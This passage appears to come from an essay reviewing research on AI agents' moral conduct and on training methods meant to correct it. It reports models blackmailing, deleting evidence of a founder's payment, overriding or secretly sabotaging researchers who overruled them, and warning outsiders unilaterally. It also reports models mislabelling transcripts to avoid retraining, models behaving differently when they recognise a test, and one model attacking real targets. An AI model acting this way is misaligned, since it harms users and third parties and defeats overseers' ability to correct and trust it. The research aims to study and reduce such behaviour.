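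Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of the later training, concentrating on safety data, on one of Anthropic's smaller models. Misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety data had rewarded it. In other experiments, they changed the model's expectations about AIs by training it further on documents and stories, and misconduct fell even though the rest of the training stayed the same. Better safety data also reduced misconduct, and these improvements persisted through reinforcement learning.

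The success of the remedies doesn't establish what caused the habit, because good stories about AIs might counteract a habit that came from something other than bad stories. The levelling off is better evidence against the idea that the safety data accidentally rewarded the habit, but long training on code could still have carried over badly. A more direct test would be to run the same scenarios on the model after pretraining and again after each later stage of training.

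### Changing the AI's name

Kutasov and colleagues also tested reversion by changing the AI's name in a scenario where it has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. They ran the scenario on Claude Sonnet 4, calling the AI Claude in one version and giving it randomly chosen names in the others. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, though the rate was still "quite high" under the name Claude.

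This supports the idea that safety training had partly attached good conduct to a character called Claude. When the prompt introduces a different character, the model can more easily act as it predicts that character would. A related gap persists in Claude Opus 4.5, which answers questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

The test doesn't show where the conduct under the other names comes from. It might come from pretraining, as in the reversion hypothesis, or from later training on other tasks. The difference between names could even come from pretraining alone, because the model may have learned to associate the name Claude with politeness from web pages about a polite assistant called Claude. Repeating the test on the model before its safety training would help, since that training could not have caused a difference that already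 existed. Reversion to another character also can't explain the misconduct that remained under the name Claude. The experiment covers only one model and one scenario.

Firms often rename the models they deploy as assistants. Given this result, a hospital that deploys Claude as "Nora" shouldn't assume that tests of Claude under its own name apply unchanged, although the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in newer models.

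### Failures in both directions

Newer models also fail in simulated high-stakes tasks, but in more varied ways. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. A language model played the other people in each scenario, and GPT-5.5 sorted the completed runs by outcome.

One scenario closely resembles the invoices. The model works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company, and he tells it to send investors a final payout figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the figure and then opened files showing a $35,000 payment to the founder's personal account and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure without her approval. It then drafted a reply to a doubtful investor that left out the payment, and deleted the payment from a company file when the founder called the entry outdated. It refused only when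 he wanted to change board meeting minutes.

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 spotted the problem and refused to send the figure. In yet another, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop.

Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure too. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should refuse to help with crimes but not try to enforce the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave, likewise favours raising concerns or declining to continue. An investor might well prefer the warning, but Lynch and colleagues argue that the model can't take it back and might be wrong about its user's guilt.

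An example with invented figures supports this reply. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 founders who close a company are committing fraud, and that the model detects 90 per cent of the frauds but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest founders. It will then warn investors about 18 guilty founders and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three in four of its warnings will be false. Reporting all 67 cases to the lawyer instead would do far less harm.

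In another scenario, a research team overrules the model's ethical objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Other models also often interfered, but nearly always told the team. In a further scenario, the model has good reason to think its company is publishing a misleading safety result. The table shows in how many of 20 runs some of the models altered records that could incriminate the founder, interfered with the experiment without authority, or themselves sent confidential information outside the company.

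| Model | Altered records | Interfered with the experiment | Sent information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

A model that does well in one column may do badly in another. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records but overrode the research team in more than half its runs, while Grok 4.3 did nearly the opposite. The last column leaves out help a model gives a person who then discloses something. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero in that column, but in an earlier run it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers.

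Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. By the formula Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error, a model that failed in none of 20 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 16 per cent, and one that failed in 13 could have a rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. These margins don't account for mistakes by the model that sorted the runs.

More importantly, the researchers were looking for failures and kept adjusting each scenario against particular models until it produced some. They developed the research scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example. A model with a low failure rate may have a different weak point that nobody looked for, so Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models. A firm also can't use the rates to predict how often its own agent will misbehave. The results do show that leading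 models in 2026 can make serious mistakes of both kinds in situations a real company might face.

### When the model recognizes a test

All of these scenarios are simulations, and a model may realize this. It might then behave better because it thinks testers are watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Either way, the result is a poor guide to what it would do at a real firm. The same problem applies to the bound on errors in new cases when a model can tell exercises from real work.

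Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the research scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so voicing the suspicion made little difference, though a real effect could easily go unnoticed in so few runs. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

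Researchers can sometimes work around this by finding and suppressing the activity inside a network that represents being in a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original blackmail scenario, its rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Changing a network's internal activity can disturb other things as well, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model no longer recognising the test. Still, the original score of zero evidently depended on something besides a settled aversion to blackmail.

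A model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the test instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

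### Inattention, obedience or disposition

Someone could accept these results and still deny that they reveal anything about a model's moral dispositions. A model that helps hide a payment may have missed the payment's significance among dozens of files, and one that blackmails an executive may be taking an instruction to pursue its goal too literally. On this view, the models' values may be fine, and the models need to read more carefully or receive clearer instructions.

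Some of the evidence supports this view. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models that helped with wrongdoing had generally failed to detect the harm. GPT-5.5 never mentioned fraud in the run where it altered the founder's file, and it refused in a run where it saw the problem. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, rewording the general instructions also changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama's violations of the bank's limit when given plain requests also look more like a failure to follow a rule than a moral failing.

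Inattention explains the blackmail less well. In one run, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead, reasoning that shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal. Gemini 3 Flash called the founder's request a "red flag" and wrote that it might be helping to cover something up, but sent the figure anyway. Lynch and colleagues treat such written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action.

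Their experiment on labelling doesn't depend on what models write about themselves. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instructions. The right answer was always no. In one version, they told the models that transcripts labelled "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. When they said this about transcripts labelled "yes" instead, Opus was wrong only 3.3 per cent of the time. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so misreading them can't explain the difference.

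In Lynch and colleagues' original test, where models could not decline to label transcripts, five Claude models gave the wrong label between 62 and 86 per cent of the time when the right one would have trained refusals away. Four models from other developers did so between 1 and 14 per cent of the time. The gap may arise because the transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AIs, subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong commitments. Unclear instructions contributed to the errors. With a stricter definition of following instructions, Opus 4.8 labelled 92.2 per cent of cases correctly. With the looser definition and the option to decline, it still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time when the right one would have trained refusals away.

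In a more serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a summary of a task in which the model had been preparing an unsanctioned attack on outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried on. When the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person, the model attacked just as often, and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never wrongly argued that a target was real, although careless reading would be expected to produce errors in both directions.

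Even where inattention is the right explanation, it doesn't make the verdict trustworthy. The neonatal nurses' skill was largely in noticing signs that other people missed, and they learned it through feedback. A model that fails to see that a payment to the founder matters lacks the equivalent skill, and it won't have learned that skill from thousands of conversations with employees who had already noticed something wrong. Excessive obedience is also a moral disposition in the sense used here, since it is a stable tendency to put instructions ahead of other people's interests.

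The reason for the failure affects what a firm can do about it. If GPT-5.5 alters the file because it doesn't recognize that the payment is significant, telling it to look out for payments to insiders may well help. But telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not change how often it attacked.

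## Whether correction in one kind of situation carries over to another

On a strict reading of the feedback condition, a model's verdict deserves trust only in the kinds of cases where training corrected it. That would rule out most high-stakes agentic choices, since no developer can write an exercise for each one. But people seem to carry a correction over to new situations. A child scolded for reading her sister's diary doesn't need a second scolding about her sister's phone, if she understood why reading the diary was wrong.

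Carry-over is the effect of correction in one kind of situation on behaviour in another. If models learn principles from corrected cases, a modest set of cases could protect a firm in situations nobody foresaw. The most detailed evidence for this comes from experiments in which Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct Claude 4's misconduct.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The team measured progress with three honeypot evaluations, which are simulated tasks that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. One was the blackmail scenario, and the others involved sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

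The team first tried the obvious remedy described earlier, training Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which it had not taken the unethical option. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though Claude had written the training scenarios to closely resemble the tests.

The next remedy kept the scenarios and changed the answers. The team added an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote its answers, then deleted it before training. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, argue openly against unjust rules, and leave the final decision to humans. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Increasing the data from 29 million tokens to about 85 million reduced it to about 1 per cent. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results,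 so the advantage of the better answers didn't come from dataset size alone.

Two transcripts show the difference. In one, written without an extra instruction, the model assesses damaged ships and may lose its job to a faster rival. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The model discusses the urgent repairs and the rival's poor safety record at length, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence. In the other, written with the instruction, the model notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Both models behave well, but the second transcript includes much more of the reasoning behind the behavior.

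A rough calculation suggests why this could matter. Transcripts in the first set averaged about 3,000 tokens. If 30 of those tokens dealt with the unethical option (a figure invented for illustration), 99 per cent of the training would have concerned how to do the assigned job. The model had also written these answers itself without special help, so it already gave them a fairly high probability and training had little to correct. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

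The paper concludes that the reasons in a training example matter more than the action. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasons, because the instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans. That may have changed what the model proposed to do as well as how it explained itself. A cleaner test would keep every action the same and rewrite only the explanation.

### Advice to people in a dilemma

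All of this training used cases that closely resembled the test. To see whether correction carries over, the team moved the dilemma from the model to the user. In the new "difficult advice" dataset, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the model only has to answer when the user asks what to do.

In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid worries about fast, automated attacks. Any defence that might affect more than 10 per cent of the network needs human approval, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. He asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25 per cent. Claude declines to choose a number, because the people who run the grid know things it doesn't. It suggests allowing automatic responses that are easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

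Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct in the honeypot evaluations about as much as 85 million tokens of near-identical cases. (Kutasov and colleagues' introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but their later comparisons imply about 1 per cent.) The model trained on advice also did best on an automated assessment of a wider range of misconduct. Training on near-identical cases nearly eliminated misconduct on the tests those cases resembled, but did not reduce it on broader measures like this one.

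After the advice training, a model in the blackmail scenario considered using the affair and rejected the idea as manipulative. It accepted its shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process.

This result is relevant to the model trained on ten thousand questions from employees who suspected fraud. What it learned from them carries over to cases where the model itself finds fraud only if advising someone who has found fraud is similar enough to finding it. These experiments are good evidence that training a model to give advice can change what it does when it faces a dilemma itself.

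But the correction carried over only when the advice was good. Claude drafted each answer with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, then compared the draft with the relevant section and rewrote it. Without the comparison and rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly better than the original 22 per cent. Leaving out the step that made users' questions more realistic raised misconduct only to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. The drafts covered the same dilemmas as the final answers, so coverage wasn't the problem. A good trainer, in Greene's sense, seems to matter as much in new kinds of situation as in familiar ones.

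The advice conversations also dealt with much the same moral issue as the honeypots, though in a different form. When the team asked Claude to generate principles for the dataset, they described the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The results therefore show carry-over from advising to acting, but not from advice about oversight to a different issue, such as the care of a dying patient. The team also tried many datasets and kept those that did well on the honeypots, which inflates the best dataset's honeypot score. That dataset's good result on the broader assessment partly answers this concern.

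### Constitution documents, stories and unused tools

Another set of experiments used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. These documents were meant to change the model's pretraining prior about how an AI behaves. If a model reverts to this prior where safety training has gaps, improving the prior should improve its conduct there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites other work in which language models resisted later training and reverted to tendencies learned in pretraining.

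The documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, some of them critical. Others were stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

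Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent of runs, even though none of the documents demonstrated how to handle the test. That is a big improvement, but a model that blackmails somebody that often isn't safe to deploy. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount the team tried.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This correlation doesn't show that one improvement caused the other, because models trained on more documents would be expected to improve on both measures. The fall in blackmail is better evidence that the models learned to act on the constitution rather than only memorizing it, since reciting a document wouldn't reduce blackmail.

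The team also changed the reinforcement learning that trains models to refuse harmful requests. Nearly all of the original exercises were plain chats with little or no background instruction. The new version kept the user's message the same but added longer, more varied instructions and a list of tools, which were never needed. Mixing in these exercises made honeypot scores improve faster during training.

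One possible explanation is that the original exercises let the model learn a rule that applied only in plain chat, and the new ones removed that difference between training and agentic work. The effect is described as substantial in the paper's introduction but as small but significant in its results section. Tools and background instructions changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

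### What a score of zero shows

Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the blackmail evaluation, but some of these scores are less informative than others. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios built like the evaluation, so their scores show only that they learned what Anthropic taught them. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models in situations unlike its training.

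The later models never trained on those scenarios, so a zero from one of them is evidence that the correction carried over. It isn't clear which change was responsible, because Anthropic also made what Kutasov and colleagues call more prosaic improvements to its data, exercises and rewards, in addition to using the methods described here.

Correction in one kind of situation does not always carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 scores zero on blackmail, but in one of Anthropic's newer scenarios, which the researchers had adjusted to provoke failures, it often interfered with the research team that overruled it. A model can evidently learn not to threaten people for its own benefit without learning to leave decisions to the people entitled to make them.

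Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work on larger ones. They also don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than the same material in chat form, and they warn that other developers may get different results.

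Anthropic built the models, designed the tests and published the results. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or training data, but they can try the same ideas on other models.

### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with open models, though it also came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this version, the model is trained on documents that discuss how it should behave and why, before it sees any demonstrations.

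In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody could have these preferences because they favour affordable things or American things. Before the conversations, they had trained one copy on documents that gave affordability as the reason, and the other on documents that gave American culture.

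When the researchers asked about other subjects, the first copy's answers favored affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second's were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. The demonstrations were identical, so they can't explain the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly, so both kinds of training contributed.

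The experiment addresses a problem from the fraud exercises. When every example fits two rules, adding more such examples can't settle which rule the model learns, but stating a reason can. A bad reason for ordinary conduct, if stated in the documents, would presumably carry over just as a good one would, since the method worked equally well for both explanations of the cheese.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misconduct, such as leaking company secrets to avoid replacement. Without this training, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, misbehaved in 68 per cent of runs. Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning reduced the rate to 48 per cent, and training on documents and then chats reduced it to 5 per cent. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rates were 54, 14 and 7 per cent. As in the advice experiment, the training chats involved no long tasks with tools. But the documents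 explained why fear of being replaced is a bad reason to act, so they addressed the temptation in the test.

The advantage of the documents may also shrink as ordinary training increases. When Li and colleagues increased the number of chats to 80,000, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the chats included reasoning. They say they would need harder tests to tell the methods apart at that point.

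They also compared three ways of writing the rules. One version gave only five core rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and a third instead added many detailed subrules, at about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20 per cent with the core rules alone to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. This experiment doesn't show that a developer should drop detailed rules, however.

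### Tests by other groups

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026), a Google DeepMind team adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on single questions that call for difficult advice, then ran four tests unlike that training. In one test, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, it acts as an agent under pressure to break rules to meet its targets. The advice training helped on all four, by mild to significant amounts, and adding documents helped on most of them.

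This is the closest thing to an independent replication of the advice result, but it is another developer's informal report on its own model and gives few figures. The documents were much harder to use than the chats. The team worked for many weeks without good results, and early models could name the traits they were supposed to have without showing them in conversation. Some of the training damaged the models' ability to use tools, and that damage can look like a principled refusal to act.

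The DeepMind team also saw a behavior carry over to questions where it didn't belong. They wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples included too few questions that needed no clarification.

The results that cast the most doubt on whether correction carries over come from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Arcadia Impact rather than at an AI developer. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter that shares out work by rules about skill, recent jobs and waiting time, or pick the cheapest crews to maximize profit. The team trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about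 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same crew.

When the policies conflicted in later tests, this model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and a version trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. These results support Li and colleagues' main finding in a different setting and with a much larger model.

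Then the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the policies disagreed and the demonstrated choice was profit. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The result sounds alarming, but the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two policies. For an ideal learner weighing two rules, each example changes the odds as follows:

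new odds = old odds × P(example if the charter rules) / P(example if profit rules)

Examples that fit both rules equally well leave the odds unchanged, even if there are thousands of them. Suppose the documents leave the odds at 9 to 1 for the charter, and an example that favours profit has probability 0.1 under the charter and 0.9 under profit (all invented figures). One such example makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 for profit. By this standard, the real model was slow to shift towards profit. If the examples had reflected what its trainers wanted, we would have called the change successful learning.

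Mistakes in real training data remain a practical worry. Suppose a developer's documents explain why an agent must not hide fraud, but a few rewarded runs in its software training show the agent covering up an error. Those runs may be the only ones in which honesty and success conflict, and they could outweigh the documents.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model follows rules that it has read about but never seen in its fine-tuning examples. The charter had seven clauses. This time the examples were consistent with the charter, but only five of the clauses applied to them. All the models learned those five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19 per cent for a version that had read unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The improvement shrank when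 the team also removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents.

The carry-over is weak, but the test is hard. Nobody could work out from a rule about skill that the crew with more deferrals should go first, in the way that someone who understands why blackmail is wrong can see what is wrong with other threats. The charter experiment is therefore better evidence of how models learn separate rules from descriptions than of how they extend a principle. The team also used only a few families of models, ran most conditions once, and may not have used the same methods as the leading developers.

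Studies also disagree about whether the benefits of constitution documents survive later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that they did. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, the documents increased charter-following by 34 per cent when followed by supervised examples, but by only 8 per cent when followed instead by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training on reasoning, and found no clear gains on more realistic tests.

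This may be partly because the later training rewarded different things. Kutasov and colleagues' runs rewarded harmless behaviour, while the crew assignments rewarded the answer that both policies gave. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, other OpenAI researchers (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded good conduct itself, using realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. They found that the models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas outside the training, and that the gains held up when people or programs tried to undermine them.

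### When more moral examples do not help

Older research suggests that models learn moral categories poorly however many examples they see. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort situations by the moral value at stake, such as fairness or authority. Situations in the same category may have little in common on the surface. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both counted as subverting authority.

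Liu and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on new cases didn't improve for one collection of situations and barely improved for the other. On a simpler task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, more examples brought accuracy close to 100 per cent. They infer that a model classifies a new moral situation correctly only if it has learned a similar one.

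Disputed labels could produce the same plateau. Someone might reasonably label the birthday party as a case of cruelty instead of authority, and if the labellers handled such cases inconsistently, no amount of data would bring accuracy near 100 per cent. Sorting situations into categories is also a different skill from deciding what to do, since people can know that a child should stay at his own party without knowing which value is at stake.

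A second experiment used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which wrote moral judgments and short rules. For each new situation, the researchers sampled training cases and ranked them by how closely the model's internal representation of each case matched that of the new situation, and by how well the model had learned the case. In more than 90 per cent of new situations, the model was more likely to repeat answers from the higher-ranked half. The feedback condition would predict this result, but the result doesn't rule out principles. A model that represented a diary and a phone as similar because both are private would produce it too.

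Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked what proportion of the most influential training cases belonged to the same moral category as the new situation. Training the models to name the category before answering improved their answers but mostly didn't increase that proportion. So the models apparently benefited from the extra information without organizing cases by moral category. These were small models trained on brief situations or single prompts and replies, without the long explanations used in the later experiments, and we can't tell from these results whether a current model would do the same.

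### Agents that stop refusing

Training on ordinary work can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to navigate websites or write code, using only harmless tasks, and then tested them on ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows some of the results before and after training, as percentages of tasks.

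| Model and type of work | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

All four models completed more harmful tasks after training, but some of the increase may be due to greater skill. A model that used to try a harmful task and fail could now succeed without being any more willing to try it. The Qwen model, for example, completed four times as many harmful tasks while also refusing more of them. Refusals are a better measure of willingness, and they fell sharply in Llama and Gemini but hardly at all in GPT-4o mini.

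Llama and Gemini seem to have learned from harmless tasks to do whatever they are asked, which is an unintended form of carry-over. The researchers restored refusals by making Llama start every reply with "I can't". It then refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also completed only 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, down from 22 per cent. An automatic search found opening phrases that restored many refusals with little effect on ordinary tasks.

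These results are compatible with the Anthropic experiments, because Hahm and colleagues included no safety examples in their training, whereas Kutasov and colleagues added data about ethics and rewarded harmlessness. A firm that buys a well-behaved model and trains it further on its own invoices is closer to the case Hahm and colleagues studied, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### Can a model see what it may do?

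The most radical objection is that no training of the model can make its actions safe. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, start from the difference between harmful text and harmful actions. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognize them. A command to delete a customer's account may be right or wrong depending on whether the user had authorized it. If auth(a) is the authority that an action a uses and A is the authority that the user granted, the action stays within bounds only when

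auth(a) ⊆ A

meaning that everything the action draws on was part of the grant. Li and Zhao argue that A is missing from the text the model reads. Training can then teach it only which words tend to accompany forbidden actions. They recommend that a separate program hold a record of what the user has allowed and check every action before it takes effect.

Their evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, developers had trained a model to reject hidden instructions in the material it reads. An attacker asked it to demonstrate account deletion as part of a quality test. The trained model complied with such attacks 78 per cent of the time, because they contained none of the words it had learned to treat as dangerous. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original model. In another study,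 models without any such training used only the access they needed in fewer than 15 per cent of requests.

This shows that training on labelled attacks can make an agent both less useful and less safe, but not that all training must fail. The original model refused to delete the account, so something in its weights could detect the danger from the text. None of the three studies tested training on explained advice, the kind that worked for Kutasov and colleagues. The text also sometimes includes the grant. The simulated bank described earlier had an explicit limit of $1,000 per transfer, and a firm can write such limits into an agent's instructions.

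Li and Zhao make a stronger case about where to enforce a known limit. If the bank's software blocks transfers above $1,000, the block works just as well on requests that no trainer thought of, because it doesn't depend on whether the model's training carries over to them.

An action can be permitted and still be wrong. GPT-5.5 was working on the founder's own laptop when it deleted his payment from the company file, so a program that checked the deletion against his permissions could have allowed it. To object, GPT-5.5 would have had to realize that removing the entry would mislead the investors.

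## Assessing a particular verdict

Someone assessing a single verdict can use the three questions about coverage, closeness and signal accuracy as a guide. They first describe the case by its morally relevant features. They then look for the nearest situations on which training corrected the model, and find out who or what judged the model there and by what standard. Next, they vary the case to see whether the verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Only then can they sensibly decide how much weight to give the verdict.

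In the first of two invented cases, a student asks a model about the footbridge dilemma, and the model answers that pushing the man is wrong.

In the second, an agent manages a hospital's drug supplies overnight. A patient on Ward A has a reservation for the last six vials of a drug and is due a dose at 6 a.m. At 2 a.m. intensive care orders all six for a patient who is getting worse. The next delivery comes at 7. Hospital rules require a pharmacist to approve any change to a reservation, but the phones and pagers are down and nobody answers the agent's messages. The agent decides to divert all six vials to intensive care.

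### Describing the case

A list of the case's moral features is a better guide to finding relevant texts than a word like "trolley" or "pharmacy", which will find texts on the same subject that may raise a different moral question. In the footbridge case, five people will die unless somebody acts, the act kills a man who would otherwise live, his body is the means of stopping the trolley, and he hasn't agreed to it. Greene would add that the harm is active and deliberate and involves direct physical force, since these features seem to drive people's reaction. The list should include every feature that any serious view of the case treats as important, because nobody knows yet which ones the model responds to.

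The list for the hospital case is longer. Two patients need the same drug, one has a prior claim, a rule requires an approval that nobody can give, and waiting is also a choice with consequences. The agent knows only what it has read, so if it hasn't opened the Ward A patient's chart, that belongs on the list too.

A model asked to list the relevant considerations may leave out something important. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios. For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. In one scenario, an AI could help more people in crisis by misleading its designers about what it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length about honesty towards the designers but didn't consider its obligations to the patients who would rely on it, which the expert had marked as critically important.

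### Finding the nearest corrected situations

The simplest tool is a search for exact matches. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an answer from OLMo, an open model, with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later training. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each, usually within five seconds. For an answer about the footbridge, it would probably find encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. Its developers warn that a matching document is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it.

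Exact search works badly when somebody has reworded the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match. The same problem would arise if someone rewrote the footbridge dilemma with a runaway mine cart instead of a trolley.

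Keyword search is more forgiving. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding goes further by turning each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows in space. Identical lists score 1. This could find the mine cart, but it might also rate a story in which parents refuse a transfusion as very close to one in which they consent, since the two share nearly all their content. A user can check for this by comparing the score of that pair with the score of two paraphrases. If the scores are about the same, the measure can't detect the difference that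 matters.

Influence functions take a different approach and estimate how the model's answer would change if a particular example had been missing from training. The usual formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Each g measures how quickly the loss on that text changes as each weight changes. H describes how those slopes change near the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for this. The result is positive when an adjustment that helps the model predict the training example also makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

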